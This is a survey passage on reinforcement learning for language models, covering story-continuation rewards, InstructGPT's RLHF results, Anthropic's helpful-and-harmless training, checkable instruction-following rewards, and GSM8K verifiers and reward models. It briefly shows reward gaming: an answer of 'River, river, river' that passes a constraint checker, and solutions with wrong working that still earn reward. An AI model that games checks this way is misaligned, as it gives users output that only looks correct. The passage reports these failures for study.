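In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained a model to continue a story from character profiles, a summary of the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. Their reward model compares two continuations by writing an analysis of both, covering qualities such as coherence and originality, and then naming the better one.

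The main text describes more than 4,000 pairs of continuations on which professional screenwriters had marked their preference. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. It gave the screenwriters' answer both times for only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third. Those pairs, with Gemini's analyses, became examples for SFT. The reward model then practised on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed. (An appendix attributes the preference data to language models, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from screenwriters.)

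On 500 new pairs, the reward model matched the screenwriters' judgments 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size, which outputs a single number. Guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues trained the writing model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value function. The model writes a group of continuations for the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Since their reward model can only compare continuations, they picked one at random as a reference. Each of the others scored +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not.

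Annotators then compared the results on 300 new prompts:

| Opponent of the new model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model after SFT only | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can improve fiction, as judged by human readers. The starting model had already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and on extracts from published novels, yet annotators preferred the version with reinforcement learning by four to one. The quality of the reward also mattered, since the full version won 62.7% of comparisons against a version that differed only in using the conventional reward model.

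The gain is in writing scenes rather than whole stories, though. The training examples were extracts of at most 2,000 characters, and every prompt supplied an outline, so the model didn't have to invent a plot or end one. Li and colleagues also warn that their reward model reflects the taste of the people who labelled its data.

### Predicting the next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) rewarded a model for plans that made the real next chapter of a recently published book easier to predict. This gave them a reward for fiction without asking anyone for a preference.

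*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes the procedure. A planning model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on the characters, the full text of the latest chapter and a brief synopsis of the next. It reasons about this material and writes a more detailed plan for the next chapter. A second model then writes the chapter from this plan.

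The reward depends on how much the plan raises the probability of the author's actual chapter. Suppose the average loss on the chapter's words is 3.0 without a plan. If a plan lowers it to 2.9, the plan has helped, and training makes similar plans more likely. A plan that leaves the loss at 3.0 hasn't helped, even if it sounds clever. The planner isn't given the chapter, so it can't earn the reward by copying.

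Like ROUGE, this reward depends on a single human-written reference, though a story could continue well in many other ways. An excellent plan for a different chapter would therefore receive little reward. But ROUGE counts only exact word matches, while a language model also assigns higher probability to text that fits the plan without repeating its words. The synopsis also narrows how the story can continue, since it already fixes the main events.

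Gurung and Lapata used GRPO to train planners with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and report that expert judges strongly preferred the resulting chapters to those from the comparison models. The judges had no part in the reward, so the planners could not have learned their particular preferences. However, the judges assessed only one chapter at a time, and a human author had supplied each book's earlier chapters and overall story.

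## Did reinforcement learning make models follow instructions?

Reinforcement learning did make models follow instructions better, judging by labelers' preferences. In 2022, OpenAI reported training GPT-3 on its customers' requests, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with reinforcement learning. In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the final model's answers to those of GPT-3. They also preferred the final model to the SFT model, although the SFT model invented fewer facts. The final model still had difficulty meeting exact requirements, such as a set number of sentences. Researchers have since trained models on requirements that a program can check, but they disagree about how well those models meet new kinds of requirement.

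### From one task to any request

The experiments on summaries and stories each trained a model for one job. GPT-3 could already do many jobs, but users had to word their text so that the answer they wanted would naturally come next. OpenAI addressed this with a set of models called InstructGPT, which it made the default on its paid service in January 2022 (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022).

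OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote more requests like it, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

Most of the training requests came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the requests by use. Open-ended writing, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, general questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%. Summarising, the subject of most of OpenAI's earlier experiments, made up only 4.2%. Over 96% of the data was in English. The team took at most 200 requests from any one customer, and tested the models on requests from customers who were not represented in the training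 data.

### Forty contractors and three datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive content, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a rough minimum on the first two tasks.

The training used three sets of prompts:

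| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote most of the SFT prompts because the team needed a first model before it could collect suitable requests. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it handled them badly. The SFT set also contains fewer distinct instructions than training items, because labelers sometimes wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the team made several items from it by changing which examples appeared in the prompt.

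The main test used customers' prompts, which made up only 11% of the SFT data but all of the PPO data. Some of PPO's advantage over SFT may therefore come from training on prompts more like those in the test, rather than from reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three because training a larger one was sometimes unstable. They ran PPO on 256,000 outputs, about eight for each prompt, with a KL penalty. For the final version, they also mixed in pretraining text to limit the drop in performance on standard benchmarks.

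All this took far less compute than pretraining. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, while GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

### What each stage added

The researchers began the comparison by giving GPT-3 only the customer's request in one setup, and in another adding a prefix with examples before the request to prompt it to follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and they chose the one that got GPT-3 the highest scores from the reward model.

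Labelers clearly preferred GPT-3 with the prefix to plain GPT-3. They preferred the SFT model to both, and the PPO model to all three. The next table gives the win rates of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT against other models of the same size. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks with instructions attached.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
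| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |
| The SFT model | 73% |

The 73% win rate over the SFT model is the best measure of what reinforcement learning added. The 85% win rate over GPT-3 also includes the effect of SFT, and it falls when GPT-3 gets a good prompt.

The win rates aren't consistent enough with one another to show how much of the total gain came from each stage. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds from successive comparisons should multiply. The SFT model beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time, which is odds of 2.4 to 1, and InstructGPT beat the SFT model at odds of 2.8 to 1. InstructGPT should then beat the FLAN model at 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time. The actual figure was 78%, with a margin of error of 4 points. The same calculation for T0 predicts 88%, but the actual figure was 79%. The formula may be too simple for requests this varied,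 because it places every output on a single scale of quality.

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times its size. GPT-3 had more knowledge but often failed to answer the request, and getting an answer mattered more to these customers.

The test prompts were written by customers using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore also tested the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

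The FLAN and T0 results show how much the choice of examples matters. Both models trained on about a million examples each, yet did worse than the SFT model, which trained on about 13,000. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

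### Did the model invent fewer facts?

For tasks in which the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarising, labelers recorded whether the model had added information of its own. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 did so in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's announcement also gives results for the SFT model, averaged over the three sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
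|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The announcement gives InstructGPT's rate of invented facts as 17.2% and the paper gives 21%, but both are far above the SFT model's 7.8%. So SFT produced the whole fall in invented facts, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it. The paper's comparison with GPT-3 is accurate, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning halved the rate.

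PPO may have brought invented facts back partly because of answer length. The answers that labelers wrote for their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, and a model that learns to answer briefly has less room to make things up. Another possible reason is that the labelers who ranked outputs were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, so an answer with a plausible extra detail could win. The training data may also have mattered, since 27% of the SFT prompts called for answers based only on a supplied text, compared with 19% of the reward model's. Comparing SFT and PPO answers of the same length would help to separate these explanations.

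SFT doesn't always produce such a low figure. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) finds that SFT on all of a model's parameters can make the model invent more, partly because it inserts words and phrases from the training examples where they don't belong.

The models ranked differently on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The SFT model scored slightly below GPT-3, while InstructGPT scored almost twice as high. The real gain was probably smaller. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the improvement. They wrote in an early version of the paper that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but only "more often" in the conference version.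 Human evaluators found a small but significant improvement, except in the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model less likely to repeat popular falsehoods, but more likely to add claims that weren't in a text it was given.

The toxicity results are good evidence that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but the difference disappeared without that instruction. When the researchers asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues call this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

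### Whose approval counted?

In these experiments, following an instruction well meant producing an output that a labeler approved of. The labeler read a prompt written by a stranger, guessed what that person wanted, and compared the outputs. Labelers did not know where an answer would appear or who would read it, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

The written guidelines asked labelers to favour clear language, reward a model for answering the question the user meant to ask, and mark down rambling. A model that satisfied these guidelines would sometimes have to depart from the words of the request.

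The guidelines also changed between training and testing. Labelers put helpfulness first when they ranked outputs for training. In the final evaluation, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, though they could still favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT under this second standard, so its success does not depend on judging it by the same rule used in training.

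Ziegler and colleagues had feared that a model might just learn to please its own labelers. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same companies, without giving them the screening test. This group had taken no part in the training, and it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did.

The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and the choices of labelers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small difference suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to the labelers.

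But both tests drew on a fairly narrow range of people. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts. The labelers were therefore judging what an unusual group of customers wanted, and writers or programmers in general might have wanted something else.

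Disagreement among labelers also limits how high a win rate can go. The original labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose that each comparison has a better output, and that every labeler independently picks it with probability q. Two labelers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which equals 0.726 when q is about 0.84. On this assumption, even a model whose answers were always better would win only 84% of its comparisons. The true ceiling against GPT-3 must be higher, because the difference between an answer and a list of further questions is easy to see. Still, a win rate of 85% is more impressive than it would be with judges who never disagreed.

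### Mistakes that remained

InstructGPT often accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and suggested that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of these theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

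It also hedged on questions that had a direct answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that it was impossible to predict the outcome accurately, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters. They think the reward model learned to favour hedging in general, so this fault may well come from the human feedback.

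Third, InstructGPT struggled with requests that set several conditions at once, such as to list ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. These requests are hard because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If each film independently had a 90% chance of meeting both conditions, the whole list would be correct only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). InstructGPT also had trouble writing summaries with a specified number of sentences.

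Some of what InstructGPT learned carried over to requests that were rare in its training. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 listed other story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog in French. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code. The team didn't measure these abilities systematically, and noticed that the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 could do such tasks too with careful prompting, and OpenAI suggests that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

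### Anthropic's assistant

InstructGPT's PPO training started from an SFT model, so its results don't show whether preference training needs answers written by people. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, skipped SFT in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Before reinforcement learning, they used only context distillation, which they describe as much closer to prompting a model than to SFT. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters.

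Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the models and saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task that involved text and chose the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

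The team repeated this training roughly every week, with crowdworkers talking to the newest policies. The crowdworkers judged that this significantly improved the models. It also produced more examples of very good replies for training later reward models.

Anthropic also paid professional writers to compose conversations with a high-quality assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that the test may not represent real tasks and that nobody was trying to make the model fail. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn from comparisons to write answers that people like at least as much as professional examples, without first imitating such examples. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, says this work significantly improved the models' ability to follow instructions.

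The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find less harmful, and the reverse was also true. This makes sense, because helping with a robbery is helpful in one sense, while refusing is harmless. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to distinguish requests to help with from requests to refuse, and larger models did so better. Policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. A good assistant therefore has to ignore some instructions, which InstructGPT had not been trained to do.

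Model size also determined whether this training helped or hurt on standard tests. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language. Without worked examples in the prompt, small models did worse after reinforcement learning, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better, improving on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. With examples, the large models did about as well as before. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about the method. Models already fine-tuned on computer code got better at programming tests after reinforcement learning on ordinary conversation, which suggests that the training improved instruction following in general.

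Neither InstructGPT nor Anthropic's assistant looked anything up, so a labeler had to judge many factual claims without evidence. WebGPT, from OpenAI in 2021, and GopherCite, from DeepMind in 2022, combined human feedback with a search for sources, and they answered questions with evidence that a judge could inspect. Bai and colleagues credit this work with making models represent explicit evidence more faithfully. A faithful answer can still repeat an error in its source, and they expected that models would need further work before they could describe themselves honestly. WebGPT's developers also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which is relevant to how much of such gains comes from the algorithm.

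### Instructions that a program can check

Labelers judged each answer as a whole, so they could prefer a good one even if it broke part of the instruction. If a user asked for at most two paragraphs, for example, a labeler might forgive a useful third paragraph or not count paragraphs at all. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model, 26.3% contained an explicit constraint unrelated to safety. InstructGPT met constraints more often than GPT-3 did, but training on human preferences taught it to do so only indirectly.

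A program can check some constraints exactly, for example by counting paragraphs, looking for a required word or testing whether an answer is in the right format. These checks can provide a verifiable reward for instruction following, for example 1 if the answer passes every check and 0 otherwise. IFEval is a widely used benchmark built from instructions of this kind. Its strict score is the share of prompts for which the model meets every constraint.

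Many constraints, such as a request for a friendly tone, cannot be checked by such a program. *VerIF* (2025) combines code with a language model that judges whether the answer meets the constraints. The training data covers constraints on length, keywords, format, content and style. The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed or replaced parts of the reward. Multi-IF tests whether models follow instructions over several turns of a conversation, and its figures are for the third turn. CFBench is another benchmark for following constraints.

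| Reward used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and language model | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| No code | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| No language model | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code and a different language model | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Removing the code lowered the IFEval score by 8 points but made almost no difference on CFBench. A second variant without code scored higher on IFEval, at 81.7. Removing the language model lowered scores on all three benchmarks, with the largest drop, 13 points, on CFBench. A reward based only on what code can check evidently leaves out much of what these instructions require.

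Like a reward model, the judge can make mistakes, and the last row shows that the choice of judge matters too. The full version used QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before it answers. Replacing it with Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice the size but doesn't reason in this way, lowered the IFEval score by almost 8 points.

Does practice on some constraints help with others? *VerIF* reports that it does. IFEval contains types of constraint that were missing from the training data, and the model improved on most of them as well, though less than on types it had practised. It did not improve on constraints about how an answer starts or ends. (Nor did it improve at answering in a specified language, but there it already had a perfect score.)

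*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It introduces IFBench, a benchmark of constraints chosen to be unfamiliar to models, and finds that most models have overfitted to a small set of constraints. IFBench remained difficult even for models that the researchers had trained specifically to follow constraints.

The two results can both be true. In *VerIF*, a constraint counts as unseen if it was missing from that project's own training data. IFEval's constraints were well known by 2025, and the starting model may already have been trained on similar ones. IFBench is the harder test because it uses constraints that developers had less reason to train on. A high score on IFEval is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow an unusual request.

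A program that checks constraints also does not measure the quality of the answer. If the instruction is "Describe the Nile in under 50 words and use the word 'river' three times", the answer "River, river, river" passes both checks. Training a model to write something useful therefore also requires a reward for quality, which people or another model must supply. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* acknowledges that its constraints can seem contrived and that many real requests have no simple check. It proposes training on a wider range of constraints, including some that a program cannot verify.

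## Did reinforcement learning make models solve more maths problems?

Yes, although choosing among many solutions helped more in the most thorough early comparison. In 2022, DeepMind fine-tuned a language model on school maths problems and then trained it with reinforcement learning. When the model gave a single answer to each problem, reinforcement learning cut its wrong answers from 41% to 31%. When the model wrote 96 solutions and a reward model helped choose among them, it got 15% wrong before reinforcement learning and 13% afterwards. Rewarding only the final answer also left more mistakes in the working. Researchers have since made reinforcement learning on checked answers more efficient, and it is now a common way to train models on maths.

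### GSM8K and the first verifiers

Maths problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI's contractors wrote with worked solutions. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In a final check, contractors solved one another's problems and still disagreed on 1.7% of the answers.

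GPT-3 did badly on these problems, even with a calculator. After supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions, the 6-billion-parameter version solved about 21% of the test problems. When the researchers trained it to give the answer without working, it solved only 5%.

Cobbe and colleagues' remedy was to train an outcome reward model, which they called a verifier:

1. The team fine-tunes a model on the training problems, but only for two passes, because with more training its solutions become too similar.
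2. The model writes 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. The verifier learns to predict these marks.
4. For each test problem, the model writes 100 solutions, and the verifier picks the one with the highest score.

This is best-of-n, with no reinforcement learning. It made the 6-billion-parameter model slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. In one test problem, a kennel has three German shepherds, which eat 5 kg of food a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kg a day each. The task is to work out how much food the kennel needs for a week. The small model's single answer was 49 kg, because it counted only one shepherd and left out how much a bulldog eats. The verifier found a solution with the correct answer, 147 kg, among the small model's 100 solutions.

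The verifier could also pick wrong solutions. Results improved as it chose from more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then got worse, probably because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A large model with a small verifier did better than a small model with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues think this suggests that verifiers may rely on rough clues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

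They also estimated that, without a verifier, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems if the trend in their results continued. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% with a model of 1.3 billion parameters and a verifier. The model had trained on new problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote as Python programs. The estimate had assumed that the training data would stay the same, and improving the data turned out to take far fewer resources than making the model larger.

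### Training on the model's own right answers

A verifier chooses among solutions but doesn't improve the model that writes them. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained that model, using a form of expert iteration. In each round, they gave the model a few worked examples, had it attempt every training problem, and fine-tuned the original model on the solutions that reached the right answer.

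This procedure is close to REINFORCE, the algorithm in the early summarisation experiments. Without a baseline, REINFORCE changes the model in proportion to

reward × gradient of log π(solution | problem),

where the gradient is the direction that makes the solution more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every wrong solution drops out, and the update is the same as fine-tuning on the right ones.

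The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves. To get round this, Zelikman and colleagues gave it a second try at each failed problem, with the correct answer as a hint. If its new solution reached the answer, they added that solution to the training data, leaving out the hint.

They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Method | GSM8K problems solved |
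|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning to give only the answer | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 10.7% |

STaR more than tripled GPT-J's score, but only to about half the score of a GPT-3 model of similar size after SFT on human-written solutions. This comparison is rough because the two models had different pretraining. The hints may not have helped on GSM8K. They supplied solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems, and the version with hints trained for ten more rounds and solved about eight more test problems.

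Hints were more useful for adding numbers. After one round with hints, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without them, it largely had to learn sums of one length before it could make progress on the next.

STaR doesn't check the reasoning, so it can train the model on bad arguments that happen to end in the right answer. This is a serious problem for multiple-choice questions, where guessing among five options succeeds 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues also tried making the model's attempts more random so that it would solve more problems, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and worse models.

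### DeepMind's comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of training one 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The researchers used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing, and had people check the model's reasoning.

Reinforcement learning started from two policies. One was the pretrained model with five worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). It used none of GSM8K's other worked solutions. The other policy had gone through SFT on all of the worked solutions.

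From each starting point, the team ran up to five rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the policy generated 96 candidates at a time, and one of three selectors decided which to use for fine-tuning:

- **Final answer:** a program keeps solutions whose answer matches the known one, as in STaR.
- **Outcome reward model:** the reward model scores all 96 solutions, and the team keeps the best.
- **Process reward model:** the policy writes 96 versions of the next step, the reward model picks the best, and the policy continues from there. The team tried this only after SFT.

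To label data for the process reward model, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, if there was one. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and later steps as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels.

### Choosing an answer by vote

At test time, the policy again wrote 96 solutions per problem. In a majority vote, the most common final answer wins. In a reward-weighted vote, each solution counts in proportion to its reward model score, and the answer with the highest total wins. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 18, and the policy writes six solutions:

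| Final answer | Scores of the solutions | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 0.7, 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

A majority vote gives 12, a mistake the policy often makes. Best-of-n gives 20, because the reward model has overrated one bad solution. The weighted vote gives 18, and the user sees the solution that scored 0.8. Weighted voting is less vulnerable to a single bad score than best-of-n, and in DeepMind's tests it lowered the error by about one percentage point. However, voting works only when a program can check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for whole numbers and hard for summaries.

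### Fewer wrong answers

The next table gives the final-answer error, so lower is better. For a single answer, the model took the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). The weighted votes use an outcome reward model, except in the last row, which uses the process reward model.

| Training | Single answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt only | 54.3% | 41.5% | 27.8% |
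| Few-shot, then final-answer selection | 36.4% | 23.5% | 16.6% |
| Few-shot, then outcome reward model | 31.5% | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| SFT only | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| SFT, then final-answer selection | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| SFT, then outcome reward model | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| SFT, then process reward model | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

With a majority vote, models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, almost as good as the 22.3% for supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, even though a final answer takes at most four tokens to write down and a worked solution takes hundreds. But the strength of the starting model mattered a great deal. STaR had used nearly the same procedure on GPT-J, which still got 89.3% of its answers wrong.

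Reinforcement learning after SFT helped more when the model gave a single answer than when a weighted vote chose among several. It cut the error from 41.1% to 31.2% for single answers, but only from 14.8% to 12.7% with the vote. Using the process reward model for the vote was enough alone to lower the SFT model's error to 14.1%, without any reinforcement learning. The sampling error on 1,319 problems is about one percentage point. Uesato and colleagues also kept whichever of the five rounds had the lowest error on the test problems, which makes the reinforcement-trained models look slightly better than they were.

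Voting and reinforcement learning probably overlap because both can turn an occasional right answer into a reliable one. This leaves open whether reinforcement learning also teaches new ways of solving problems. Voting on 96 solutions gave the larger gain, but reinforcement learning's ten-point gain on single answers matters more for a product that has to answer quickly.

A reward model's scores can also help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. When the SFT model with the process reward model skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A tutoring program could use these scores to avoid showing students doubtful answers.

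### Right answers with wrong working

In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained from a few-shot prompt on final answers calculated that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer, 12. The researchers chose this example because it was especially bad, but it shows how a program that checks only final answers can add solutions with faulty reasoning to the training data.

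To measure trace error, two people checked the working for mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers from each system. The main figure is the average of their two error rates. The lower end of each range counts a solution as faulty only if both people found a mistake, and the upper end counts it if either did.

| Training | Choice of solution | Trace error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then final-answer selection | Majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
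| SFT only | Majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| SFT, then final-answer selection | Majority vote | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Few-shot, then final-answer selection | Outcome-weighted vote | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Few-shot, then outcome reward model | Outcome-weighted vote | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| SFT only | Outcome-weighted vote | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| SFT only | Process-weighted vote | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
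| SFT, then outcome reward model | Outcome-weighted vote | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| SFT, then process reward model | Process-weighted vote | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The models in the first two rows had nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the one trained only on final answers made many more mistakes in its working than the SFT model. Their ranges overlap, but the difference is probably real because the SFT model did better on both the strict and lenient counts. The systems with trace errors between 3% and 6% are too close to rank. For the system with the lowest trace error, the two readers never agreed that a solution was faulty.

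Readers often disagreed because mistakes in a solution with the right answer can be subtle, and some of the mistakes they marked were trivial. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions with correct answers and marked mistakes. In one, the only fault was a blank line, and in another it was a negligible rounding error by the calculator. A third was nonsense that changed a class of 30 boys to three and repeated itself for a dozen lines, but still reached the right total.

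### Why an answer key can teach a model to check steps

An outcome reward model reduced trace error a surprising amount, given that its training labels came only from final answers. Even more surprisingly, its predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with labels based on final answers (77%).

Consider a five-step solution with a mistake in step four that leads to a wrong answer.

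| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Step label | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

The outcome reward model predicts after every step whether the final answer will be right. When a solution starts correctly but later goes wrong, the first step contains no sign of the mistake. Correct first steps usually come from solutions that succeed, so the model tends to predict "right", which matches the step label but not the outcome label.

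This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared at the last step alone, where nothing remains to predict. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the reward model finds it easier to recognise sound steps than to work out the answer and compare it with the solution's. A reward model that learns this shortcut will give nonsense a low score even if it ends in the right number.

That would also explain why selecting solutions with the outcome reward model worked better than selecting them with the answer key. Starting from the few-shot prompt, it lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% and produced fewer wrong answers. The researchers warn that this may not happen outside maths, where bad reasoning can more often lead to a highly rated result.

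None of these methods carried over well to other problems. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, the models got between 63% and 68% wrong, with no clear difference between types of training. Minerva, a much larger Google model with more maths in its training data, got 29% wrong on such problems.

### Step labels on a larger scale

With fewer than 10,000 step labels, the process reward model did about as well as the outcome reward model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels and found that labelling steps worked clearly better. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. They had fine-tuned it for a single round on its own correct answers, only to teach it to put each step on a new line, and did not train it with reinforcement learning.

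Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current process reward model scored highly but that had a wrong final answer. Each contained a mistake that the reward model had missed, so labelling it was especially informative. In a smaller test, one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

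A solution's score is the probability that all its steps are correct, which the researchers calculate by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. Six steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.74. Five steps at 0.99 and one at 0.40 give 0.38, so one doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. The method slightly favours short solutions, because every extra step lowers the product.

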